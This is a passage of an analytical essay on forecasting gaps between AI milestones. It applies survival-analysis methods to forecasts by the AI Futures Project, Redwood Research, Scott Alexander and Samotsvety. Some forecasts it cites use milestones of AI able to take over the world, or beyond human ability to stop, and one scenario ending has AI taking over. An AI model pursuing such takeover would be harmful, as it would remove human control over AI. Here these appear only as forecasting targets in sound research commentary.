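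Kokotajlo made a related argument in a July 2026 interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). His team's proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would have the United States and China agree to slow AI development. If the agreement later collapsed, he said, developers would restart with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power as they would have had without a deal, so progress would be faster. The plan therefore calls for destroying data centres built after the agreement if the deal breaks down.

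The length of the gap depends a lot on why A is late. If governments hold AI back while chip factories keep running, the research problems are no harder than before and companies have more computing power to solve them, so a shorter gap seems likely. If A is late because the problems are harder than expected, later problems may be harder too. In that case, the takeoff starts with more computing power but gains less each year. Some of the project's simulations stall after AI takes over research, and reach ASI only as computing power increases. Slow growth would prolong those gaps, while a takeoff driven by better software would benefit more from the large initial stock. The AI Futures forecasts now assume no deliberate slowdown, so the relevant correlation is among futures in which A is late for technical reasons. Kokotajlo's argument is weaker for those futures, though his point about inefficient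 methods still applies.

### The gap from one fixed year

*Takeoff Forecast* assumes that a superhuman coder (SC) arrives in March 2027, as in the *AI 2027* scenario, and that training compute does not increase afterwards. Under these assumptions, its median date for artificial superintelligence (ASI) is April 2028, about 13 months after SC.

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide this period into three stages. For each stage, they estimate how long human researchers would need on their own and how much AI would speed them up at the start and end. The first stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher. They give a 15% chance that the first SC already qualifies as one, and otherwise expect the stage to take humans four years without AI. They estimate that AI makes software research 5 times faster at the start of this stage and 25 times faster at the end. A simulation that gradually raises the speedup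 from 5 to 25 gives a median of 0.3 years for the stage. Four forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated 0.55 years.

The last stage, from an AI far better than any human researcher to ASI, would take humans 95 years, with an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million years. AI would speed up research 250-fold at the start of this stage and 2,000-fold at the end. Even at 2,000 times normal speed, a million years of work would take five centuries, which helps explain why the 80% interval for ASI runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

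A has only one possible date in this forecast, so the difference of medians and the median gap are both 13 months. The dates of the stages in between are uncertain, so the same may not hold for them. The medians for the superhuman AI researcher and its far better successor are July and November 2027, but the four months between them is a difference of medians and may not equal the median gap.

Kokotajlo and Lifland censor the simulations that finish after 2100, meaning they keep them and mark them as late. More than 10% of the simulations finish that late, so dropping them would have moved the published median to a date before the 45th percentile of the full set.

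The 13-month gap may not apply to other years. When the forecast came out, Lifland's own median for SC was 2030. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, he explains that the team set the scenario close to what its members saw as the single most likely year, which for him was well before his median. Adding 13 months to 2030 would assume that the gap doesn't depend on when SC arrives, and the group's next model contradicts that.

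### Gaps stated as medians and quartiles

In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, directly estimated the time between milestones. His first milestone was AI that helps an AI company's research staff as much as a tenfold increase in their working speed. He gave it a 25% chance by January 2027 and 50% by January 2030. His median estimates of the time from that milestone were 1.5 years to AI that could automate virtually all remote work and 2 years to AI that could plausibly take over the world if no countermeasures were taken.

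Adding 1.5 years to January 2030 gives mid-2031, but Greenblatt didn't give that date as his median for remote work, and the invented example shows how far off such a sum can be. Half a year is the difference between two median gaps, so it isn't necessarily the time he expected between automated remote work and a plausible takeover. He later moved his dates for the first milestone to October 2027 and January 2031.

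In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he discusses the connection between dates and gaps in more detail. His median estimate for the gap between AI that succeeds 80% of the time at programming tasks that take a person a month and full automation of research engineering is around 2 years. He puts the next gap, to full automation of AI research and development, at very roughly 3 months to 1.5 years. He expects each gap to be shorter if the milestone that starts it comes early.

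His probabilities seem to rely on this. He put a tentative 25% on month-long tasks by the start of 2028 and about 15% on full automation of AI research and development by the start of 2029. Suppose the gaps did not depend on the date and month-long tasks were very unlikely before 2027. Then even if AI mastered month-long tasks at the start of 2027, only two years would remain for both gaps, and the gap to automated engineering alone has a median of about two years. Full automation would arrive in time in fewer than half of the futures that make up the 25%, so they would contribute less than 12.5%. The rest of the 15% would have to come from futures in which AI masters month-long tasks during 2028 and reaches the remaining milestones within months. The 15% is easier to reach if the gaps are shorter when month-long tasks arrive early, or if one breakthrough achieves several milestones at once.

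Greenblatt also gives a reason why a short gap might be followed by a longer one. If full automation of engineering soon follows month-long tasks, engineering may have been surprisingly easy to automate. The rest of AI research would be no easier, and AI would have more of it left to learn, so he would expect a longer gap to full automation. Consecutive gaps can therefore be negatively related even if each tends to be shorter when it starts early.

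*My AI Opinions*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post by Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, gives quartiles for AGI instead of a single median. Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then forecasts the time from AGI to each of four other milestones.

| Time from AGI to | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
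|---|---|---|---|
| AI that is clearly smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI that does at least half of knowledge-work jobs in practice | 3 years | 10 years | not given |
| Superintelligence that could produce a century of new technology in a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| The point at which people could no longer stop a hostile AI | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

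Quartiles show how skewed the gaps are. Alexander's upper quartile for the gap between AGI and superintelligence is five times his median, and adding medians would be badly misleading. His median AGI date of 2034 plus his median gap of ten years gives 2044, but the chance of superintelligence by then would be only about a third if the gap were independent of AGI's date and the probability were spread evenly between his quartiles. He also describes his most likely scenario, with AGI in 2031 and superintelligence in the late 2030s. Because both dates belong to the same scenario, subtracting them gives a valid gap of six to eight years, but it is not a median.

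He declines to give an upper quartile for the time until AI does half of all knowledge work. He argues that by that point, other changes will have made the idea of AI spreading through the economy obsolete. Other changes can therefore make the second milestone obsolete before it is reached, and recording such a future as a very long wait would misdescribe it.

Alexander concludes from the medians of 4 and 10 years that in most futures AI will surpass the top geniuses before ordinary AGI has finished spreading through the economy. The medians alone don't guarantee this. Suppose that surpassing the geniuses takes 4 years with 51% probability and otherwise 100, while spreading through the economy independently takes 10 years with 51% probability and otherwise 1. The medians are still 4 and 10 years, but AI surpasses the geniuses first in only 26% of futures. With Alexander's actual quartiles,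 and the same assumptions of independence and evenly spread probability, the figure is roughly 60 to 70%, depending on what happens beyond ten years, so his conclusion still holds.

Alexander doesn't say whether his gaps depend on when AGI arrives, and his reasons support different answers. He lists AI's ability to improve itself as an argument both for early AGI and for short gaps, so the two would tend to occur together. But his reasons for long gaps include shortages of computing power and limits to current methods that take effect only after AGI. In those cases, AGI would arrive early and anything better would take much longer.

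All these figures assume no catastrophe and no international pause, although Alexander gives about a 40% chance that the United States and China agree on a well-designed pause before the point of no return. A pause that ended before AGI would mainly delay AGI, while one that began after AGI would lengthen the gap by as long as the pause lasted.

### Adjusted and unfinished simulations

According to the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, the simulation gave a 26% chance that the gap from AC to ASI would be less than one year and a 43% chance that it would be less than three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%. This shortens the median gap from more than three years to a little over two, if the probability is spread fairly smoothly between one and three years. As with his date for TED-AI, he was mainly allowing for the automation of hardware and the wider economy. This takes longer to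 have an effect than better software does, so he raised the three-year figure much more than the one-year figure.

Halstead made a similar correction in August 2026, but applied it to each simulation separately. As the AI Futures Project's update explains, he drew a maximum takeoff length at random for each simulation, with equal chances of two years, five years, ten years and no limit. If the gap between AC and TED-AI was longer than the maximum, he shortened it to the maximum. He also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum takeoff length, to allow for delays the model might have missed.

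This procedure shortens long gaps substantially. In the invented example with independent gaps, it would leave only a quarter of the 20-year gaps at full length and spread the rest equally over 10, 5 and 2 years. It would also shorten a quarter of the 5-year gaps to 2 years. The median gap would fall from 5 years to 2, and the mean from 9.4 to about 5. In Halstead's forecast, half of the simulations have a limit of five years or less, so the median gap from AC to TED-AI cannot exceed five years, whatever the model's equations produce.

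This cap runs from the arrival of AC instead of ending at a fixed calendar year, so late arrivals get as much time as early ones and no simulation drops out. The shorter gaps reflect Halstead's view that takeoffs of more than five years are quite unlikely, whereas those in the truncated example result only from the calendar cutoff.

He then reweighted the simulations to match his own forecast for AC, which is less confident and lowers the probability of arrival by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Simulations with AC before 2030 count for less, and those with AC after 2035 count for almost twice as much. Each simulation keeps its own gap, so the adjusted forecast preserves any tendency in the model for late AC to go with slow takeoff. Drawing the AC date from one distribution and the gap from another would have lost that link.

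The same update lowered the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs because it accounted for companies having to retrain a model before it benefits from better algorithms. Retraining limits how quickly one improvement can lead to the next.

The December 2025 post doesn't give an exact end date for the simulations. A footnote says they run "into the 2050s and onward", and Lifland's must run to at least 2062, since that was his 90th percentile for AC before his adjustments. Neither the post nor the August 2026 update reports a gap calculated only from the simulations that reach the later milestone.

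Such a figure could look quite different from the published ones. Suppose Lifland's 43% is a share of all the simulations that reach AC, and 14% of those ended before reaching ASI. Dropping those 14% would raise the share with a gap of less than three years from 43% to 50% and lower the median gap to three years. Keeping them would leave the 43% correct if each simulation ran for at least three years after AC, because any gap still unfinished by then is longer than three years.

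## Estimating gaps when observation stops

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, such as the time from an operation to a death or from a machine part's installation to its failure. Researchers can rarely watch every case to its end, so the field has standard ways to estimate waiting times from incomplete records. For AI milestones, the cases are simulated futures, so these methods can estimate the gap a model implies but cannot show whether the model is right.

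### Incubation periods early in an epidemic

Early in an epidemic, health authorities mostly learn of an infection when the person falls ill. Someone infected a week ago appears in the records only if the incubation period, the gap from infection to illness, was shorter than a week. Statisticians call this right truncation. The records leave out cases whose gaps are too long to have ended yet, and don't show how many such cases there are.

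AIDS was an extreme case because its incubation takes years. Researchers in the 1980s studied patients who had caught HIV from a blood transfusion, because the transfusion date showed when they were infected. But they found these patients through their AIDS diagnoses, so they missed anyone who was infected but still well. Lui, Lawrence and colleagues (1986), in *A model-based approach for estimating the mean incubation period*, warned that the simple average of the recorded incubations, 2.6 years, was too low. Medley, Anderson and Cox (1987), in *Incubation period of AIDS in patients infected via blood transfusion*, estimated a mean of 8.23 years for people infected between the ages of 5 and 59, 5.5 years for older patients and just under 2 years for young children. The 2.6 and 8.23 figures come from separate analyses, so the threefold difference is only a rough measure of the effect of correcting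 for the missing patients.

Early COVID-19 data allow a cleaner comparison of estimates with and without a correction for truncation. *Incubation Period and Other Epidemiological Characteristics of 2019 Novel Coronavirus Infections* (Linton, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2020) used public reports of cases up to 31 January 2020. Its main estimate of the incubation period uses 52 people who did not live in Wuhan, where the outbreak began, so a short visit or a known contact limited when they could have caught the virus. The mean was 5.0 days without the correction and 5.6 days with it. For the time from first symptoms to hospital admission among living patients, the correction raised the mean from 3.9 days to 9.7. The corrected admission figure is shaky because its 95% interval runs from 5.4 to 17 days and it relies on a long-tailed curve that fitted the uncorrected data worse than the alternatives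 did.

A growing epidemic makes the problem worse because most infections are recent. Linton and colleagues assumed growth of about 14% a day, which doubles infections every five days. At that rate, a person with a ten-day incubation period is only half as likely to have fallen ill by the cut-off as a person with a five-day one. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* shows the effect on 65 Wuhan cases known by 20 January. The correction raises the mean incubation period from 3.49 days to 4.69, and the estimated share of people who develop symptoms only after a 14-day quarantine from 0.06% to 0.75%. Data up to 9 February, with 162 cases, gave a corrected mean of 4.84 days, close to the earlier corrected estimate.

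Other choices can matter as much as truncation. *Estimation of incubation period distribution of COVID-19 using disease onset forward time* followed travellers forward from their departure from Wuhan and estimated a median incubation period of 7.76 days, compared with a corrected median of 4.6 days in Linton and colleagues' data.

### Correcting for the missing cases

The basic correction compares each recorded gap only with the gaps that could have entered the records. If a case began at date a and records stop at date T, a gap of g years contributes

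f(g) / F(T − a)

to the likelihood, where f is the density of gaps and F their cumulative probability. The denominator is the chance that a gap starting at a ends in time. A case that began late has a small denominator, which allows for the long gaps that would have gone unseen.

Lagakos, Barraj and De Gruttola showed in 1988 how to do this without assuming a curve for f. *On a simple estimation of the proportional odds model under right truncation* summarises their approach as treating the process in reverse time, which amounts to starting with the longest gaps. The method works on the earlier two-milestone example with independent gaps. Of 100 simulation runs in the proportions of that example, 76 reach B by 2050, and keeping only those runs shortens the median gap from 5 years to 1.

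Only runs with A in 2028 leave enough time for a 20-year gap. Of these 40 runs, 16 have one, so 40% of gaps last 20 years and 60% are shorter. Every run leaves enough time for a 5-year gap. Among the 60 finished runs with gaps of 5 years or less, 20 have a 5-year gap, which is a third. A third of 60% is 20%, and the remaining 40% of gaps last one year. These match the original probabilities, so the median is again 5 years. The calculation requires knowing the date of A in each run and assuming that the gap doesn't depend on that date.

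### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

A modeller has more information than the epidemiologists. A simulation also records the runs that had reached A but not B when it stopped, so the gaps in those runs are censored rather than truncated.

The usual method for such data comes from Kaplan and Meier's *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (1958). They imagined testing 100 items for two years and adding another 1,000 at the start of the second year. In the first batch, 30 items survive one year and 15 survive two. In the second, 250 survive their single year. Dropping those 250 because their second year is unknown leaves 15 two-year survivors out of 850 items, or 1.8%, which they call "an absurd result". They instead multiplied two survival rates. Across both batches, 280 of 1,100 items survive their first year (25.5%), and in the first batch 15 of the remaining 30 survive their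 second (50%), so an estimated 12.7% survive both.

The general formula for the share of gaps longer than t is

S(t) = product of (1 − d / n) over every observed gap length up to t

where n is the number of runs still under observation at that length and d is the number that reach B there. A run counts in n for as long as it lasts and then drops out. For the 100 runs with a 2050 cut-off, the 24 unfinished ones consist of 12 with A in 2034, which the simulation follows for 16 years, and 12 with A in 2044, which it follows for 6.

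| Years after A | Runs still under observation | Runs that reach B | Share that continue | Share of gaps longer than this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 60/100 | 60% |
| 5 | 60 | 20 | 40/60 | 40% |
| 20 | 16 | 16 | 0/16 | 0% |

The last column first falls below 50% at 5 years, so the median gap is 5 years. A simple count gives the same median here because all the unfinished runs last longer than 5 years.

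If the simulation stops earlier, in 2045, 46 runs are unfinished, and 18 of them have had only one year since A. At one year, 40 of the 100 runs reach B, as before. Kaplan and Meier count arrivals before losses when both fall at the same time, so the 18 drop out after this step. That leaves 42 runs at 5 years, of which 14 reach B, so the estimated share of gaps longer than 5 years is 60% × 28/42 = 40%. Counting the 18 as gaps of more than 5 years would raise that share to 46%. The median is still 5 years, even though almost half the runs are unfinished.

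### When late arrivals have less time

Kaplan and Meier assume that the length of a wait is unrelated to how long anyone could observe it, but caution that "in practice this assumption deserves careful scrutiny". This assumption often fails for successive milestones, because a late A leaves less time to observe the gap that follows. If late arrivals also tend to have long gaps, the runs whose observation ends early are the ones that would have taken longest, and the estimated gap is too short.

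Wang and Wells (1998), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Successive Duration Times under Dependent Censoring*, measured this bias with simulated pairs of waits. They estimated the share of second waits that exceed a certain length, which was truly 56%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate was correct on average when the two waits were independent. It fell to 52% when the waits were correlated so that, of any two cases, the one with the longer first wait had a 60% chance of also having the longer second wait. When that chance was 75%, the estimate fell to 47%.

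The same thing happens in the earlier forecast where an early A goes with a short gap. With a 2045 cut-off, 27 of the 30 runs with A in 2044 drop out after one year. Of the 33 runs left at 5 years, 15 reach B, so the estimated share of gaps longer than 5 years is 60% × 18/33, or 33%. The true share is 40%. In the forecast where an early A goes with a long gap, the estimate is too high, at 43%.

Moving the cut-off to 2040 makes the estimate less accurate. The runs with A in 2044 are then left out of the calculation because they haven't reached even the first milestone. In the forecast with early A and short gaps, 37 of the remaining 70 runs have a one-year gap, so the estimated median is 1 year. This is correct for futures in which A arrives by 2040, but it is four years shorter than the median for all futures.

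Wang and Wells correct the bias by weighting each case by the inverse of the chance that observation would have lasted long enough to include it, so a case with a one-in-four chance counts four times. In their simulations, this cut the error to less than half a percentage point. The method works because their simulated cases have different observation limits, so some cases with a long first wait are still observed for a long time afterwards. A simulation that stops every run in the same year has no such cases. If every run stops in 2045, a run that reaches A in 2044 cannot show a 5-year gap, and weighting the observed gaps cannot make up for the missing ones.

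### Gaps longer than any observed

Kaplan and Meier leave the curve undefined beyond the longest observation if that observation is of an unfinished case. With the 2045 cut-off, the curve stays at 40% from 5 to 17 years, the longest that any run lasts after A. The curve therefore gives a median but no upper quartile.

To go further, an analyst has to assume a shape for the distribution. Suppose a simulation shows only that 40% of gaps last more than 5 years. Then 90% of gaps end within about 13 years if B has a constant yearly chance of arriving, but within 30 years if the gaps follow the heavy-tailed curve introduced earlier, rescaled to fit.

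AIDS researchers faced this choice when they estimated incubation times. The *AIDS* data set covers 258 adults infected by transfusion and measures time from April 1978. The documentation of coxrt, a software package for right-truncated data, gives June 1986 as the end of collection for the transfusion cases. Nobody in such records could have an incubation much longer than eight years, which is about the mean that Medley and colleagues estimated. With a mean that high, much of the distribution lies beyond the records and has to come from the assumed curve. *Transfusion-associated AIDS cases in Europe* (1991) reports median incubations from 6.5 to 11 years, depending on which of two standard curves the researchers chose and whether they included diagnoses from 1988.

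An analyst can also show how the answer changes with the assumption. The coxrt documentation does this for patients infected from 1983 onwards, whose longest observable incubation was 3.5 years. If no incubation in older patients exceeds that limit, people infected at 59 or younger develop AIDS at 3.2 times the rate of older patients. If 55% of the older patients' incubations exceed it, the ratio is 7.7. The data can't show which share is right, but the younger group develops AIDS faster under every share tested.

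### Cure models and the restricted mean

Some gaps never end. Medical statisticians met this problem with patients whose disease never returns after treatment, and developed cure models for it. These models separate never mass from timing, as the earlier formula for F(t) does, but they apply the idea to waits:

S(t) = c + (1 − c) × S₀(t)

Here c is the probability that B never follows once A has arrived, and S₀(t) is the share of waits longer than t among cases that reach B. The analyst estimates both from the data.

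The data often constrain c much less than the timing. *A model-based estimate of the mean incubation period for AIDS* (1988) estimated the two separately using data from 84 men. It estimated that 99% of infected men would develop AIDS, with a 90% interval from 38% to 100%. The estimated mean incubation period was 7.8 years, with an interval from 4.2 to 15 years.

A curve that levels off and stays level is evidence for a large c, but slow arrivals can produce the same pattern. In the 2045 example, the curve is flat for twelve years, and a cure model fitted to it would put c at about 40%, even though B arrives in all of the remaining futures, 20 years after A. For a test in which half the items fail within a day and the rest still work after 1,000 days, Kaplan and Meier advise reporting 50% survival at 1,000 days, not forever.

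The restricted mean avoids the question by averaging the gaps after capping them all at a stated horizon h, so it is finite even if some never end. It equals the area under S(t) from 0 to h. With the 2045 cut-off and a ten-year horizon, that is

1 × 100% + 4 × 60% + 5 × 40% = 5.4 years

which is correct for the full forecast too. The mean of the finished runs alone is 2.0 years. Like Halstead's cap, the horizon runs from the arrival of A. It has to be published with the figure, since a 17-year horizon gives 8.2 years for the same runs, and it can't exceed the longest time under observation.

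### Running longer and asking again

A modeller can usually avoid most of these estimates by letting the simulation run longer. A median gap requires at least half of the runs that reach A to reach B as well, and an upper quartile requires three quarters. Runs that reach A late need as much time afterwards as the early ones, so stopping each run a fixed number of years after A works better than stopping them all in the same calendar year. If computing time is short, the modeller can extend a random quarter of the runs and count each one four times for the years after the original cut-off. This is Wang and Wells's weighting, and it works now because some of the late runs have a long enough record.

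Running the simulation for longer won't help if the model's equations rule the milestone out, as METR's do for full automation, and it adds little if the modeller doesn't trust the inputs for distant decades. In those cases, it is better to publish the Kaplan–Meier curve up to the last trusted year, along with the share of unfinished runs.

The Kaplan–Meier steps also work for human forecasts, with percentages in place of runs, if the forecaster has given joint probabilities for A and B up to 2050, including the chance that A arrives and B does not. Most people give only a separate date for each milestone, and no estimator can pair those up. But a forecaster, unlike a patient who has left a study, can still be asked about the missing part. Useful follow-up questions are how likely B is to come within one, five and twenty years of A, and how likely it is never to come, first if A arrives early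 and then if it arrives late. LEAP could ask these in a later wave, though the new answers would also reflect whatever the panellists had learned since their first ones.

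## Why forecasters attach conditions

Some forecasters deliberately leave out part of a distribution. LEAP asks about AGI before 2100, the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody slows AI down, and other groups assume that no war or catastrophe disrupts AI development. Some of these conditions are better justified than others, and some make it much harder to recover an unconditional forecast.

### Dates, events and states of the world

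A date condition limits the forecast to futures in which the milestone arrives by a certain year, as LEAP's does. An event condition limits it to futures in which something else happens, often at a given time. The AI Futures Project used one when it looked only at simulations that reach a superhuman coder (SC) in 2027. A state condition assumes certain circumstances as AI develops, such as no war or no laws that limit training.

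Forecasters can combine conditions. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop on whether a project led by the US government would build the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold. Participants put the chance at 34% on average, assuming that the first such AI appears in the United States by 2035. The six professional forecasters averaged 28% and the five policy experts 40%. A reader who thinks the assumption has a 60% chance of being true can infer a chance of about 20% that a government-led project builds the first such AI by 2035, but cannot infer the chance that one does so later.

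With a date condition, multiplying by the probability of the condition is enough, because the futures that fail it contain no arrival before the cut-off. Futures that fail a state condition may still contain one, so the conversion needs a second forecast:

F(t) = q × F₁(t) + (1 − q) × F₀(t)

Here q is the probability that the condition holds, F₁ is the cumulative probability when it does, and F₀ is the cumulative probability when it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that nobody deliberately slows AI development before 2031. The milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. The overall chance is then

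60% × 50% + 40% × 10% = 34%

Without the 10%, a reader would know only that the probability lies between 30% and 70%, or between 30% and 50% if a slowdown can't make the milestone arrive sooner.

Conditioning on a date can also make some states of the world more likely. In this example, the milestone has a 34% chance of arriving by 2030, and 30 of those 34 percentage points come from futures without a slowdown. So 88% of the futures in which it arrives by 2030 have no slowdown, compared with 60% of all futures. A forecast truncated at an early year mostly describes progress without a slowdown, even if the forecaster never mentions slowdowns.

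### Whether and when

Asking separately whether and when a milestone will arrive makes it easier to see what people disagree about. Two experts may expect AI to advance at the same speed, while only one thinks a nuclear war could end the research. A single median date would mix their views on speed with their views on war.

LEAP's condition separates the two questions only roughly, since an arrival in 2101 counts as no arrival. The question of whether AGI will ever arrive would separate them more cleanly but is harder to answer. That question came up when Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records, asked its members for the years by which AGI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Samotsvety (2023) shows no 90% year for two of the eight forecasters, who both put the chance of AGI ever arriving at between 80% and 90% because a catastrophe might prevent it for good. One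 of them added that the risk of catastrophe rises as people use more advanced AI, for example in nuclear command and control.

The other forecaster gave AGI a 39% chance by 2030, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Leaving out the futures without AGI means dividing these figures by the probability that AGI ever arrives, which is between 0.8 and 0.9. That moves the median only two to four years earlier. But the conditional 90% year could fall anywhere from just before 2050 to after 2100, because it is the year when the original forecast reaches between 72% and 81%. The forecaster called the 80–90% range very uncertain, so leaving the year blank was reasonable.

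Samotsvety's mean 90% year, 2164, leaves out the two of its eight forecasters who gave no date. The middle two answers among the other six are 2120 and 2200. If the two blanks count as later than any date, the middle two answers among all eight are 2200 and 2250.

A condition also guarantees that a median exists, however likely it is that the milestone never arrives. This is a weaker reason to use one, because the resulting median can make an unlikely milestone look near, as Davidson's does. Forecasters can always give the probability of arrival by a few fixed years without a condition. Samotsvety also gave these probabilities, which averaged 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100.

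### With and without a catastrophe

The group's earlier forecasts allow a nearly direct comparison between conditional and unconditional estimates. Samotsvety (2022) put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at 81%, assuming no catastrophe happens first, and the chance of AGI by 2100 at 73% with no such condition. For each figure, the group collected eleven forecasts, dropped the highest and lowest, and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds.

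If the two milestones were the same, and an earlier catastrophe ruled them out for the century, q would be 73/81, or 90%, and the forecasters would be giving a 10% chance to a catastrophe coming first. That fits the 10% to 20% chance of "never" that two members gave a few months later. But the milestones are defined differently, and the individual answers suggest this may matter. The highest forecast with the condition was 99.5%, while nobody went above 80% without it. If the milestones were the same, the person who gave 99.5% would have to think there was about a 20% chance of a catastrophe coming first.

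War is another reason to expect a delay. Samotsvety noted that its 31% forecast for AGI by 2030 depends heavily on whether China blockades or invades Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. It added that AGI by 2030 is roughly "20% more likely" if there is no such conflict. This could mean 37% (a fifth more than 31%) or 51% (20 points more).

The conversion formula helps choose between these readings. Futures with a conflict can't contribute a negative amount to F, so q × F₁ can't exceed F. A conditional figure of 37% therefore requires at least a 17% chance of conflict by 2030, and 51% requires at least 39%. The 37% reading seems much more likely to be what the group meant.

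### Trends far beyond the data

Modellers may also distrust their own output for distant years. The AI Futures Project bases its December 2025 forecasts on a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. In a footnote, it gives a rule of thumb, inspired by Lindy's law, that a trend is likely to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The forecasters say they would never confidently extrapolate this one for thirty years. They still run their simulations into the 2050s and beyond, but warn that reality is more likely to diverge from the model the further ahead they go.

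The trend started with models from 2019, so it was about six years old. If its remaining life follows the heavy-tailed curve used earlier, it has a 50% chance of lasting another six years and a 17% chance of lasting another thirty. That makes it sensible to distrust dates after 2050, but it also implies a 50% chance that the trend breaks by about 2032, Lifland's median for AC, and a cut-off at 2050 would not address that risk.

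Truncating a forecast is the wrong way to handle doubts about the model, because it makes the forecast more confident. If 70% of simulations reach the milestone by 2050, dropping the rest raises the probability of arrival by 2050 to 100%. Censoring the rest, which means recording only that they had not reached the milestone by 2050, keeps the probability at 70%.

### Planning for part of the future

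Some plans are useful only if AI arrives within a certain period. In the first invented forecast, the milestone has a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, a 40% chance of arriving between 2031 and 2045, and a 30% chance of arriving later or never. A funder might have to choose between a quick project that helps only in the first case and a longer one that helps only in the second. Truncating the forecast at 2045 raises the first two probabilities to 43% and 57% but keeps their ratio at three to four. If the projects would do equal good when they help, the funder should choose the longer one with or without truncation.

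A forecast truncated at 2045 works only for comparing projects whose value depends on AI arriving by then. To compare one of these projects with pandemic prevention, a funder needs to know that AI has only a 70% chance of arriving by 2045. The truncated forecast also makes a project that would help only after 2045 appear worthless.

*AI 2027* used a different condition for planning. It has one ending in which AI takes over and another in which people keep control. Lifland told AXRP that the second ending came partly from asking what success would look like and which decisions would lead to it. The team also worried that readers would take a single ending as a sign of great confidence.

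They spent some time trying to write a good ending that would still work if a slowdown of two or three months wasn't long enough to make AI safe, but they couldn't make the international politics realistic. In the published version a short slowdown is enough, and Lifland agreed that humanity is luckier in it than it should expect to be. The failed drafts were useful evidence about q, because if people who know the subject well can't write a believable route to a condition, that condition is probably unlikely.

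### As fast as is technically feasible

In an appendix to its 16 August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project said that all its forecasts would from then on assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The group considered this more informative than trying to account for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. It said it had not been very clear about whether its earlier forecasts were for when milestones would actually appear or for when they would appear under the fastest feasible progress. Its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasters allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but in practice they "hadn't thought much about this", and some had explicitly assumed the opposite.

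There are good reasons to make a forecast conditional on governments not slowing AI down. The project's model covers computing power, research labour and the automation of research, and its forecasters have thought much more about those than about how legislatures will behave. A government deciding whether to slow AI down also needs to know what will happen if it does nothing. A forecast that already allowed for government action would make the danger look further away, and so weaken the case for that action.

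These forecasters are also trying to bring about a slowdown. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July and a set of proposals called *How to pace the US frontier* eleven days before the clarification, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. An unconditional forecast from them would therefore partly be a forecast of whether their own efforts succeed.

But which forecast is informative depends on the reader. Someone choosing a degree or planning a pension has no influence over whether governments act, and needs to know when AI is likely to arrive in practice. The clarification gives no value for q or F₀, so these readers have to estimate both themselves. Publishing q and F₀ alongside the conditional forecast would serve both groups of readers.

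The change also makes older figures harder to compare with newer ones. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, four months before the clarification. The August update describes the group's timelines as slightly shorter again. If an author had allowed for slowdowns in April and stopped in August, some of the change in that author's forecast would come from the new condition. The group doesn't identify in its account which authors had allowed for slowdowns.

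The new wording is still ambiguous. Read literally, it excludes wars, recessions and companies' own pauses as well as laws, but the only example in the appendix is government intervention. The project's next update assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which keeps wars and recessions in the forecast. The two wordings could produce noticeably different dates, since conflict over Taiwan alone changed Samotsvety's 2030 figure by six points, on the likelier reading of the group's note.

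### The no-disruption assumption

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, uses another condition. It asks respondents when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and tells them to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" (AI Impacts, 2022). This clearly excludes a nuclear war. But a law that limited only AI training would leave most of science alone, so one respondent might allow for such a law while another ignored it.

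The survey handles some political delays through its definitions instead. It asks respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. For narrower tasks, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not the lab would choose to. A milestone therefore counts as reached even if a company that could build the system holds back, but a ban on the underlying research would still delay it.

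The no-disruption assumption appears before the question about tasks but not before a similar one about occupations, for which the median is about 70 years later. Grace and colleagues mention this difference in wording as one possible cause of the gap, but it can't be the main one. The tasks forecast reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so it is at roughly 30% in 2037, when the occupations forecast reaches 10%. For the assumption alone to explain the difference between 30% and 10%, respondents would have to think a major disruption of science by 2037 was at least two-thirds likely.

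A condition like this is also less likely to hold the further ahead the forecast goes. If a major disruption has a 3% chance each year, the chance of avoiding one for the 24 years from the 2023 survey to 2047 is 48%. The q in the conversion formula therefore needs a date too. Lifland told AXRP about a similar problem in scenario writing. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance each month, an author who always picks the most likely outcome for the next month will never include it, even though the chance that it happens at least once in five years is 84%.

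### Observing a condition and imposing it

A forecast for "futures where no slowdown happens" can differ from a forecast for what would happen "if slowdowns were ruled out." The first considers only the possible futures in which no slowdown occurs, while the second considers all possible futures and rules out slowdowns in each, including those in which governments or companies would otherwise have stepped in. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, introduced notation to distinguish the two, with P(A | C) used when C is observed and P(A | do(C)) when someone brings C about.

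The difference matters for AI because alarming progress itself prompts slowdowns. Suppose AI is equally likely to be on a fast path or a slow one, and a slowdown is more likely on the fast path:

| Path | Chance | Chance of a slowdown | Arrival by 2030 without a slowdown |
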